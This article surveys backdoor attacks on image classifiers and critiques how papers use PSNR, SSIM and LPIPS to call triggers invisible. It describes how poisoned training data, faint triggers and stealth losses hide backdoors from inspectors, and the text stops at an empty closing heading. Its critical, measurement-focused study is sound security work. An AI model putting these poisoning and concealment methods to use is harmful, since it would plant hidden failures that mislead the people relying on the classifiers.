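# Measuring whether people can see image backdoor triggers

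## What is a backdoor trigger, and who might see it?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" and "speed-limit sign". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands or millions of labelled examples. A backdoor attack also teaches the network to give an answer chosen by the attacker whenever a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The network works normally on all other pictures, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

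People sometimes look at the images that contain a trigger, though, so researchers who propose new attacks often describe their triggers as invisible. Whether a trigger is invisible depends on who is looking and what other information they have.

### A traffic-sign example

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the best-known example in *BadNets*. They took a dataset of 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs, with every sign labeled as a stop, speed limit or warning sign. They made copies of some stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained a network on both the originals and the doctored copies.

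The backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on unaltered signs, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. When a stop sign carried the yellow square, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. A small picture of a bomb had the same effect 94.2% of the time, and a flower 93.7%. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

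A poisoned image is one that the attacker has altered or relabelled and placed in the training data. A triggered image is any image that carries the trigger, whether in training or afterwards. The photograph of the Post-it note is triggered but not poisoned, because no network trained on it.

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network, then tests it on held-out pictures. None of those pictures has a yellow square, so the network passes. Chen, Liu and colleagues considered a weaker attacker, who can only add a few files to someone else's training set, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 photographs of faces were enough for the backdoor to work more than 90% of the time.

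### Labels, poisoning rate and success rate

The yellow-square attack is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned pictures show stop signs but carry the label "speed limit". Anyone who opens one of those files can see the mismatch, whatever the trigger looks like. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that such files take little work to find. They poisoned 100 images in a training set of 50,000, trained a second classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its picture. The 300 worst fits included about 20 poisoned images, whereas a random draw of 300 would have included fewer than one on average.

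A clean-label attack leaves the correct label in place. The simplest version adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the attacker's target class. This barely works, because the network can recognise those pictures by their ordinary content without learning the trigger. Turner and colleagues addressed this by first distorting the pictures slightly, so that they were hard for a network to classify but a person would still agree with the label.

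Clean-label attacks have improved since, though unevenly. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on ten backdoor attacks. With 0.3% of the training images poisoned, a clean-label attack called Narcissus succeeded 98.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. On Imagenette, which has larger pictures, it succeeded 13.6% of the time.

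That 0.3% is the poisoning rate, the share of training images that are poisoned. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) lists rates from 0.5% to 50% in earlier papers. A low rate helps the attacker hide because there are fewer poisoned images for an inspector to find.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t], where T adds the trigger to image x, f is the model, y is the true class and t is the target class. The condition y ≠ t excludes images that already belong to the target class. Without it, an accurate ten-class model with no backdoor would score about 10%.

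### The common kinds of trigger

Six kinds of trigger recur in the literature on visibility.

- An opaque patch, as in BadNets, replaces a few pixels with a fixed pattern. On small benchmark images it is usually a little square in a corner.
- A faint overlay, known as Blend, mixes the whole picture with a second image. Chen and colleagues compute αk + (1 − α)x, where x is the picture, k is the overlay (they used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise) and α sets how strongly it shows.
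- A slight warp moves the existing pixels and adds nothing. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, shift the points of a coarse four-by-four grid by small random amounts, spread the shifts smoothly over the picture, and apply that same distortion to every triggered image.
- Reduced colour depth is the trigger that Wang, Zhai and Ma, in *BppAttack*, proposed in 2022. By default they round each colour channel to 32 levels instead of the usual 256. They also scatter the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, a technique called dithering, to remove the unnatural patches that rounding can leave.
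- A change in frequency components treats a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to pixel-sized ripples. In FTrojan, the attack that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, introduced, the attacker alters one medium and one fine wave in the colour information, to which the eye is less sensitive than to brightness. The result is a weak texture across the whole image.
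- A natural object makes no attempt to be unseen. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, have an image generator paint in something that suits the scene, such as a red flower beside a dog. The object can also be real: for *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), ten volunteers posed with seven everyday objects for a set of 3,205 face images, with no digital editing.

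A faint trigger gives the network less to learn from, which limits how faint an attacker can make it. In 2026 tests by Tajalli and colleagues, the opaque patch succeeded at least 86.7% of the time on all four datasets at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. At the same rate, the fainter BppAttack succeeded only 4.7% of the time on one dataset and 1.0% on another. Tajalli and colleagues warn that an attack may seem stealthy only because the network never learned the backdoor.

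### Three observers

Suppose the attacker gives up the yellow square for a gentle warp. Three different people might still catch it.

One viewer has both the triggered image and the untouched original. This person can flick between the two, or subtract one from the other and brighten the result, and almost any change will show. Papers on backdoors often print these brightened differences. Nguyen and Tran show the difference at double strength, and the FTrojan paper multiplies its trigger until the texture appears. Every full-reference metric also compares these two images, since it is a score computed from an altered image and its original.

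Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that during a real attack nobody compares the poisoned images with their benign versions. A defender might have the originals if the attacker started from a public dataset, but a simple file comparison would then find every altered image without relying on eyesight. For the attacker, closeness to the original is therefore mostly a rough proxy for looking ordinary. A tiny patch that changes very few pixels can look like a mistake, while the red flower looks as if it belongs in the picture even though it changes a good deal of it.

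The second observer checks a dataset without the original images for comparison. This person sees each picture with its label, among thousands of others, and can notice a wrong label, an object that doesn't belong in the scene, or an odd mark that recurs within one class. The attacker has a strong reason to avoid detection, because an inspector who removes the poisoned images before training prevents the backdoor from forming. Chen and colleagues explicitly aimed to make the trigger hard to detect, even for people examining the poisoned images.

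Hiding the trigger is not enough to hide a dirty-label attack. The standard version of FTrojan changes the labels, so an inspector who finds nothing wrong with the pixels can still notice a frog labeled "ship". The same paper also presents a clean-label version, which needed a stronger trigger (magnitude 50 instead of 30 on CIFAR-10).

Sometimes nobody inspects the dataset for triggers. WaNet and BppAttack both assume an attacker who runs the whole training process. In Nguyen and Tran's scenario, the customer receives a finished network and never sees the images used to train it.

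The third observer watches the inputs to a system already in use, and could be a guard beside a face-recognition gate, an administrator checking uploads, or a passer-by at a stop sign. This person sees a single picture or the physical scene itself, with no original or label to compare it with, and probably only briefly. They may also see the system's output, which is another clue if, for example, it identifies a stop sign as a speed limit. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) explain in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* that suspicion is a risk for the attacker, because an administrator who finds an input suspicious may audit the model, repair it, or drop the company that supplied it.

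Some attackers don't have to worry about this observer. Turner and colleagues note that in some settings nothing limits how visible the trigger is once the model is in use, so the attacker can train with a faint pattern and later show a bold one. Chen and colleagues did this by blending sunglasses into 57 training photographs at 20% strength, which made the glasses hard to see, and then testing with fully opaque glasses. The attack worked more than 90% of the time, and a guard would see the glasses but have no reason to find them suspicious.

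An attack can therefore differ in visibility between the training images and the test images. For Narcissus on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a largest pixel change of 0.063 in the training images and 0.188 in the test images, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A score computed on the training images does not measure how visible the trigger is to the guard, who sees the test images.

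### How triggers came to be called invisible

Only some of the earliest backdoor papers aimed for invisible triggers. Gu and colleagues called their backdoors stealthy because the networks passed accuracy tests and because nobody can easily read a network's behaviour from its weights, but the yellow square they used as a trigger was plainly visible. Chen and colleagues, writing the same year, wanted triggers that people would overlook, and they offered example pictures as evidence. They list three measures for judging an attack, which are its success rate, its success rate with the wrong trigger, and the network's accuracy on clean images, but none of these measures what a person can see.

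*Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (2018) reprinted images with triggers from earlier attacks, judged their anomalies easy to spot, and proposed replacing the triggers with two kinds of weak perturbation.

In 2019 Li and colleagues hid a trigger in images using steganography, the craft of hiding messages inside other media. A colour pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, and changing the last binary digit of any of them changes it by only one, which people cannot normally see. Li and colleagues wrote a text string into those last digits as the trigger. The network learned longer strings more easily. A 200-character string took 300 passes through the training data, while a 600-character string took 11. But longer strings also spilled over into more significant digits and changed the picture more. A second attack used computed noise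 as the trigger and limited its size using Lp norms, a family of measures of total or largest pixel change.

Li and colleagues defined the triggers' invisibility by two existing scores. LPIPS compares a trained neural network's responses to the original image and the version with the trigger. PASS aligns the two images and then applies SSIM, which compares their brightness, contrast and pattern region by region. Both scores need the original image, so they describe the first observer's view. But the administrators Li and colleagues were worried about have no original to compare.

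Later papers mostly kept the scores but set a stricter standard for calling a trigger invisible. Nguyen and Tran found earlier triggers easy to spot, including the wavy stripes and fake reflections that were meant to blend in. They called the warp used in their own method, WaNet, "imperceptible by even sharp-eyed people". A year later, Wang, Zhai and Ma reported subtle artefacts in WaNet's images that people could find. Both papers backed their claims with small human studies as well as example images.

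Some of these researchers had doubts about the numbers. The FTrojan paper calls measuring visual fidelity an open problem, but reports SSIM, PSNR (average pixel error on a decibel scale, where higher means closer) and a neural-network-based score. Wang, Zhai and Ma wrote that Lp distances and SSIM do not align with human vision.

The scores became routine despite the doubts. *3S-Attack* (2025) defines PSNR as a measure of a trigger's stealthiness, with a higher value meaning a stealthier attack. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM as the standard measures of visual quality, and contrasts them with how well a backdoor hides inside the model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) calls LPIPS and SSIM the "two standard metrics". By October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues were computing ten image scores for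 each attack, and they open their paper by complaining that the field still defines and measures stealthiness inconsistently.

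## What do Lp distances, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS calculate?

All four kinds of score are full-reference metrics, meaning that each compares the original picture, x, with the same picture after the trigger is applied, x′. Tajalli and colleagues intend such scores for researchers who are testing an attack or have full access to a model, not for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor which images carry it.

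A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Research software often rescales them from the usual 0-to-255 range to a 0-to-1 range.

One invented trigger for such a picture is a patch that changes a 3×3 block of pixels by 0.8 in all three colours, which alters 27 values. A second invented trigger changes all 3,072 values by 0.075, or about 19 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The patch looks like a tiny, stark square. The second trigger looks like a slight brightening if all the changes go upwards, or a fine grain if some go up and others down.

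### Lp distances, mean squared error and PSNR

An Lp distance adds up the changes in the individual values, and the number p sets how heavily the big changes count:

Lp = (Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is the i-th value of the original picture, x′ᵢ is the matching value of the triggered picture, and Σᵢ means the sum over all values. Papers use four versions.

- L1 is the plain sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. It rises with every extra value that the trigger touches.
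- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones with the same total.
- L∞ is what the formula approaches as p grows without limit, which is the largest single change. Altering more values by the same amount or less does not affect it.
- L0 is a count of the values that changed at all, by whatever amount. It does not follow from the formula, but it goes by the same family name. Some people count pixels instead of values, which would make the patch 9 and not 27.

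Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change, where N is the number of values in the picture:

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts that error on a decibel scale:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(R² / MSE)

R is the largest value a pixel can take, either 1 or 255. PSNR goes up as the error goes down. Halving every change adds about 6 decibels (dB), and dividing every change by ten adds 20. Two identical pictures have an infinite PSNR.

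The two invented triggers come out as follows.

| Score | 3×3 patch | Faint change everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 27 | 3,072 |
| L1 | 21.6 | 230.4 |
| L2 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| L∞ | 0.8 | 0.075 |
| MSE | 0.005625 | 0.005625 |
| PSNR | 22.5 dB | 22.5 dB |

The triggers are equally close to the original by L2 and PSNR, but the patch is more than ten times closer by L1 and more than ten times further away by L∞. Real triggers differ in the same way. Tajalli and colleagues measured an L1 of 13.2 and an L∞ of 0.811 for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, compared with 230 and 0.191 for the Blend overlay.

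L2 and PSNR agree in the table because they contain the same information. PSNR is calculated from MSE, which is the square of L2 divided by N. On pictures of one size, triggers therefore always rank in the same order on both, and reporting both adds no evidence.

L2 and PSNR respond differently to a change in picture size. The same 3×3 patch on a 224×224 picture still has an L2 of 4.16, but its PSNR rises to 39.4 dB because the error is averaged over 49 times as many values. The faint change keeps its PSNR of 22.5 dB, but its L2 grows to 29.1. A PSNR therefore means little without the picture size. For example, DFBA, one of the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues tested, uses a patch of fixed size. Its L2 was about 3 on both CIFAR-10 and the larger pictures of Imagenette, but its PSNR rose from 25.3 dB on CIFAR-10 to 33.1 dB on Imagenette.

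None of these formulas depends on where a change falls. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (2014), a survey, shows that shuffling the pixels of both pictures in the same way leaves the MSE unchanged, even though neither picture is recognisable any more. The sign of each change and the content of the original don't affect the result either, so a change of 0.075 counts the same in a clear sky as in a gravel path.

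Attackers like L∞ partly because it is easy to control. In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) compute a trigger for image-denoising networks step by step, and after each step they clip any value outside a fixed range. Li and colleagues, who hid text in the last binary digits of pixel values, used at most four digits per value. That caps the change at 15 out of 255, or an L∞ of 0.059, and they considered anything larger a dramatic difference. They based the cap on their own judgement of what people can see, which the L∞ formula does not measure.

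### SSIM

In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) wanted a score that followed human opinion better than MSE. They assumed that human vision has adapted to pick out structure, so they compared small neighbourhoods of pixels instead of individual pixels.

The calculation moves a window of 11×11 pixels across both pictures, one pixel at a time. Pixels near the middle of the window count most, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. At each stop the calculation yields five numbers. Two are the average brightness of the original and of the triggered picture, μ₁ and μ₂. Two are the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, which measure contrast. The fifth is the covariance σ₁₂, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places in both pictures. Three ratios then compare brightness (l), contrast (c) and pattern (s):

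l = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

c = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

s = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

The score for the window is l × c × s, and SSIM is the average over all windows. Wang and colleagues set C₃ to half of C₂. This lets the last two ratios merge into one, and gives the formula that most papers print:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

Each ratio equals 1 when the two windows match and falls as they differ more. The pattern ratio can be negative if the trigger swaps light and dark.

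The constants are C₁ = (0.01R)² and C₂ = (0.03R)², or 0.0001 and 0.0009 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. They keep the ratios stable where a window is nearly black or nearly flat. An earlier version of the index had no constants and predicted human ratings poorly, probably because of flat areas. Wang and colleagues call their choice of 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" but found that the exact values made little difference in their tests.

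Unlike PSNR, SSIM depends on both the sign of a change and what surrounds it. If the faint trigger brightens every pixel of a single grey channel by 0.075, contrast and pattern stay the same and only the brightness ratio drops. It falls to 0.99 where the original averages 0.5, and to 0.86 in a dark area that averages 0.1. This follows Weber's law, a rule of human vision under which people respond more to relative changes in brightness than to absolute ones.

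If the same 0.075 is added or subtracted at random at each pixel, L1, L2, L∞ and PSNR stay the same. Local SSIM drops to about 0.14 in a perfectly flat area but stays around 0.93 in a strongly textured one (standard deviation 0.2). Texture also hides noise from people, so SSIM again matches human vision here.

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison by distorting a photograph of a boat in five ways, each tuned to an MSE of 210 for pixel values from 0 to 255. SSIM was 0.99 for a uniformly brightened copy, 0.92 for one with stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white specks, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression. In a second test, they started with a noisy picture whose SSIM was 0.30 and adjusted its pixels to maximize or minimize SSIM without changing the MSE. The highest SSIM they reached was 0.93 and the lowest was −0.54.

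A change can be easy to see and still get a high SSIM. The contrast-stretched boat visibly differs from the original, but Wang and colleagues thought it deserved its high score because it had lost almost no information and still looked good. They wanted to measure quality, and they warned that "some distortions may be clearly visible but not so objectionable". An attacker who cites SSIM as proof that a trigger is invisible is using a quality score to measure visibility.

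The researchers' human data also measured image quality. They made 344 compressed versions of 29 colour photographs, 175 with JPEG and 169 with the newer JPEG2000 format. Between 13 and 25 people, mostly male college students, rated each version on a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent". SSIM predicted the average ratings better than PSNR on every measure the researchers used. They had not fitted SSIM to the ratings, so the test was fair, but it covered only compression. They did not ask people whether a picture had been altered, and none of the pictures contained a patch, an overlay or a warp.

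### LPIPS

LPIPS uses a neural network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) presents versions built on three such networks: AlexNet, VGG and the much smaller SqueezeNet.

LPIPS runs both pictures through the network. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with one response per channel at each position. A channel detects one kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The AlexNet version uses the responses from five layers, which have 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 channels.

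The calculation first rescales the list of responses at each position to length 1, so that only their proportions count. It subtracts one picture's list from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, then squares the results and adds them up. Finally it averages over the positions in each layer and sums over the layers:

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − a′ₗₚ)‖²

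In this formula, l is a layer, nₗ is the number of positions in it, and p is one of those positions. The terms aₗₚ and a′ₗₚ are the rescaled responses to the original and the triggered picture, wₗ is the list of channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. The double bars with the small 2 mean squaring the entries and adding them up.

LPIPS rises when the trigger changes which patterns the network detects, and rises further when it does so over much of the picture. Identical pictures score 0, and there is no natural upper limit. A score near 0 shows that this network's weighted responses barely changed, but it doesn't show that the pixels barely changed. Tajalli and colleagues measured 0.0002 for BppAttack on CIFAR-10, 0.048 for Blend, and 0.165 for DFST, an attack that applies a style filter to the whole picture.

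The weights come from human choices. Zhang and colleagues cut photographs into patches of 64×64 pixels and distorted each patch in two ways. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the original patch with both versions and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, JPEG compression, warps and the typical flaws of image-generating networks. The researchers collected about 484,000 judgements, which took about three seconds each.

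The researchers used about 300,000 of those judgements to fit the weights. A small extra network took the two LPIPS distances for each pair and predicted which version people had picked, and training adjusted the channel weights to improve its predictions. Whenever a weight turned negative, the researchers set it to zero, since a bigger difference in some pattern should never make two pictures count as more alike. Roughly half of AlexNet's 1,152 weights ended up at zero, including 80% of those in the first layer, which has the finest grid.

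Zhang and colleagues counted how often each score agreed with people's choices on test patches. Random guessing would agree half the time, and one person's choices would match another's only 73.9% of the time.

| Score | All six test sets | Outputs of real image-processing programs |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% | 60.3% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 59.8% |
| AlexNet, all channels weighted equally | 68.9% | 65.0% |
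| AlexNet, fitted weights (LPIPS) | 69.8% | 65.3% |
| Another person | 73.9% | 69.5% |

The right-hand column is the fairer test because the LPIPS weights were fitted to the same types of distortion that appear in the other test sets. LPIPS beats L2 and SSIM by about five points in the right-hand column. Most of that lead comes from the network, since fitting the weights added only 0.3 points.

"Which of these two is closer?" is a different question from "do you notice anything?" Zhang and colleagues also tested the second question, on a smaller scale. They showed a patch for one second, left a quarter-second gap, then showed a distorted version for one second and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "same" for 27.9% of the distorted patches. Scores that did well on the first task generally did well on this one. But the researchers used these answers only to check the scores,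 so the weights in LPIPS do not reflect them, and participants still saw the original every time.

### Settings that change the score

Two papers can apply the same formula to the same triggered images and report different numbers, and many of the reasons are unrelated to the trigger.

**Pixel range.** L1, L2 and L∞ are all 255 times larger on the 0-to-255 scale than on the 0-to-1 scale. PSNR and SSIM correct for this through R, but only if R matches the data. If a program receives pictures on a 0-to-1 scale and R stays at 255, every PSNR is 48 dB too high, so both invented triggers score 70.6 dB instead of 22.5 dB. The error in SSIM is less obvious. Its constants become so large that they outweigh the other terms in the formula, and an all-black picture compared with an all-white one scores 0.87 instead of almost 0.

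Wang and colleagues computed SSIM on brightness alone. In their data the colour channels made little difference, but Wang and colleagues cautioned that this would not hold for colour pictures in general. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows pairs of colour images that SSIM rates as nearly identical despite plainly visible differences.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a common conversion to grey, which adds 21.3% of red, 71.5% of green and 7.2% of blue. A patch that changed only blue by 0.8 would change grey by 0.058. FTrojan puts its trigger into the colour information, so the trigger should also have little effect on SSIM computed in grey.

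Other programs include colour. The video tool FFMPEG weights brightness at 80% and each of two colour signals at 10%, while *AudioLift* (2026), a paper on animated heads, averages SSIM over red, green and blue. PSNR's treatment of colour also varies, and in video work it is commonly computed on brightness alone.

**The SSIM window.** By default, the popular Python library scikit-image calculates SSIM differently from the 2004 paper, using a 7×7 window in which all pixels count equally. *DSSIM* (2022) lists the two options a user must set to get the original version. Venkataramanan and colleagues ran thirteen versions of SSIM with their default settings on 3,000 distorted pictures that people had rated. The rank correlation between SSIM and the ratings ranged from 0.605 to 0.755. The better versions shrank large pictures first, as the inventors of SSIM recommend.

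Picture size also affects SSIM when pictures are small. The photographs in the 2004 tests were typically 768×512 pixels, and the researchers halved their width and height before computing SSIM, so the window spanned about 3% of the width, compared with a third of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture.

SSIM also depends on how close a patch is to the edge of the picture, because most programs use only windows that fit entirely inside the picture. A 32×32 picture has room for 484 windows of 11×11 pixels. A 3×3 patch in the centre overlaps 169 of them, while the same patch in a corner overlaps just 9, and only at their outer edges, where pixels count least. Moving a patch into the corner, where backdoor papers usually put it, therefore raises SSIM and leaves PSNR unchanged.

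**The LPIPS network.** LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet are not comparable with each other, because the networks have different layers, channels and weights. Tajalli and colleagues used AlexNet, while *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, mainly uses VGG. Zhang and colleagues found that the three matched human choices about equally well (between 69.2% and 70.0% with fitted weights), so none is clearly the right one, and a paper needs to state which it used.

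The LPIPS weights were trained on 64×64-pixel patches. For larger images, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Texture Transfer for Single Image Super-resolution* (2018) describes cutting the image into 64×64 pieces and averaging their scores. CIFAR-10 images are smaller than the patches, at only 32×32 pixels.

AlexNet's grid shrinks from layer to layer. With a 32×32 input, the last three of its five layers have only one position each, and with a 64×64 input they have nine each. Some people therefore enlarge small images before computing LPIPS, but this also changes the trigger. Smooth enlargement softens the hard edge of a patch and blurs pixel-sized grain. LPIPS values for CIFAR-10 from different papers are hard to compare unless both papers give the size of the network's input.

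**Averaging PSNR over images.** An attack paper usually reports one PSNR for a whole set of triggered images, which can be calculated in two ways. *AudioLift* computes a PSNR for every video frame and then averages the decibel values. *Quality assessment of the MPEG-4 scalable video CODEC* (2009) describes averaging the squared error over the whole sequence and then converting that average to decibels.

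Suppose a trigger changes one image a lot (an MSE of 0.01, or a PSNR of 20 dB) and another very little (0.0001, or 40 dB). Averaging the two PSNRs gives 30 dB, but averaging the MSEs and converting the result to PSNR gives 23 dB. Averaging PSNRs always gives a figure at least as high, and the gap widens when a trigger affects some images much more than others. If the trigger leaves even one image unchanged, that image's PSNR is infinite, and so is the average PSNR.

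## What scores do attack papers accept as proof of invisibility?

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS have no built-in threshold at which a change becomes visible. Researchers who use these scores to argue that a trigger is invisible have to choose a threshold themselves, or claim only that their trigger scores better than someone else's.

Some researchers score the trigger only after making it. Others also use a score while making it, either to limit the measured change or to penalize larger changes, and then report the finished trigger's score as evidence.

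### Scores used while making the trigger

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain* (Yue, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses SSIM as a hard limit. Its clean-label attack alters a few wave patterns in pictures of the target class. A program strengthens the change step by step, measuring the SSIM between the original and altered pictures each time. Once SSIM drops below 0.9, the program searches within the last step for a strength that keeps SSIM just above 0.9.

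On CIFAR-10, the finished trigger had an SSIM of 0.9024 and a PSNR of 24.11 dB, and Yue and colleagues cite both figures as evidence that it is "well-hidden". The SSIM was almost certain to be close to 0.9 because the search targets that value. The PSNR is a little more informative because the search didn't use it.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, used PSNR as a penalty. Their attack works on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and has a separate trigger for each class, so the attacker can choose any answer. A neural network generates the triggers. It learns by reducing its loss, a number that combines the things its designers want to avoid:

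L_stealth = max(0, p − PSNR)

L_total = (1 − β) L_stealth + β L_attack

Here p is the lowest acceptable PSNR, or floor, and L_attack is high when an existing classifier fails to give the attacker's chosen answer. The constant β, which balances the two terms, is 0.01. If p is 30 dB, a picture at 27 dB adds a penalty of 3, while pictures at 30 dB and 40 dB add none. Making a trigger fainter than the floor requires therefore doesn't reduce the penalty further. With floors of 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34 dB, the triggered pictures averaged 26.4, 28.7, 30.0, 32.4 and 34.1 dB, respectively.

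INACTIVE, an attack that Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, presented in 2025, has no such floor. Its target is an image encoder, a network that learns from unlabelled pictures to turn an image into a list of features. Other people then build classifiers on top of it. For each picture, the part of the loss that concerns visibility is:

L_stealthy = λ₁ LPIPS + WD − λ₂ PSNR − SSIM

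WD is the Wasserstein distance, which here measures how much the features of triggered pictures, as a group, differ from those of clean ones. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ bring the terms to a similar scale. Any improvement in a score lowers this loss, however good the score already is.

The encoders INACTIVE attacks are trained on randomly recoloured copies of each picture and learn to ignore the recolouring, so they also tend to ignore a faint trigger that resembles it. Another part of INACTIVE's loss therefore rewards triggers whose colours differ from those of the recoloured copies, while the visibility terms keep that difference small.

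The resulting triggers averaged an SSIM of 0.963, a PSNR of 35.9 dB and an LPIPS of 0.009 on small pictures. All three scores were in the loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also report FSIM, another measure of similarity between two images, and FID, which compares two sets of images. Neither was in the loss, and INACTIVE beat all eight rival entries on both, so its advantage extends beyond the scores it was trained on.

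Arazzi and Nocera (2024), in *Let's Focus*, added LPIPS to their loss to make a plainly visible trigger less noticeable. They attack federated transfer learning, in which several parties jointly train the last layers of a network and leave its early layers fixed. Because the attacker cannot train the fixed layers to detect a new pattern, the trigger imitates features of the target class. It also covers the part of the picture that most influences the classifier. This often alters the main subject, so the LPIPS term keeps the trigger closer to the original pixels.

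*An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) combines three controls: a penalty on the largest pixel change, an SSIM term with a weight of 0.1, and a fixed transparency chosen by experiment. The printed formula adds SSIM to a loss that training minimises, which would favour pictures that look less like the originals, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

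### The values that researchers call invisible

The table lists scores from these papers and from *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* next to the researchers' own descriptions of the triggers. A dash means the paper does not give that score.

| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INACTIVE, small pictures | 35.9 | 0.963 | 0.009 | Imperceptible | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
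| IU with a 34 dB floor, ImageNet | 34.1 | 0.906 | 0.191 | Imperceptible | Lin and colleagues |
| ISSBA, ImageNet | 31.3 | 0.733 | 0.124 | Invisible | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
| IU with a 26 dB floor, ImageNet | 26.4 | 0.694 | 0.414 | Imperceptible | Lin and colleagues |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-10 | 24.1 | 0.902 | – | Well hidden | Yue and colleagues |
| WaNet, small pictures | 14.2 | 0.770 | 0.074 | Invisible | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
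| Alternative triggers, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.19–0.25 | 0.13–0.14 | Imperceptible | *Removing the Trigger* |
| BAVT, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.9995 | 0.084 | Natural | Gong and colleagues |
| BLTO, small pictures | 29.7 | 0.842 | 0.009 | Not invisible | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
| Univ, ImageNet | 19.3 | 0.824 | 0.297 | Visible | Lin and colleagues |
| BadEncoder patch, small pictures | 14.1 | 0.836 | 0.077 | Obvious | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
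| DBAVT, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.991 | 0.046 | Visible | Gong and colleagues |
| Input-Aware, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.014 | 0.236 | Perceptible | *Removing the Trigger* |

ISSBA and Input-Aware make a different trigger for each picture, and Univ blends a pattern over the whole picture. The "alternative triggers" are small changes, computed separately for each picture, that set off a backdoor planted with another trigger.

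No cut-off in any of the three score columns separates the triggers that researchers call hidden from those they call visible. The triggers called hidden have PSNRs from 14.2 dB, a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 50 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, to 35.9 dB, a change of about 4 steps.

Some contradictions occur within a single paper. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe WaNet as invisible and the BadEncoder patch as obvious, but their PSNRs differ by only 0.1 dB, and the patch has the better SSIM. INACTIVE and BLTO have almost the same LPIPS, yet a table in the paper marks only INACTIVE as invisible. Elsewhere the paper calls BLTO "relatively stealthy".

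In two papers, the researchers trusted their own impression of the pictures over the LPIPS score. Gong and colleagues looked at example pictures and judged that DBAVT's triggers are easy to see and BAVT's are not, although DBAVT has the lower LPIPS. Arazzi and Nocera describe their trigger as less noticeable than earlier ones, which they consider easy for a person to detect. But on CIFAR-10, the best version of their trigger had an LPIPS of 0.029, about twenty times the 0.0015 of a plain square.

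### Where the cut-offs come from

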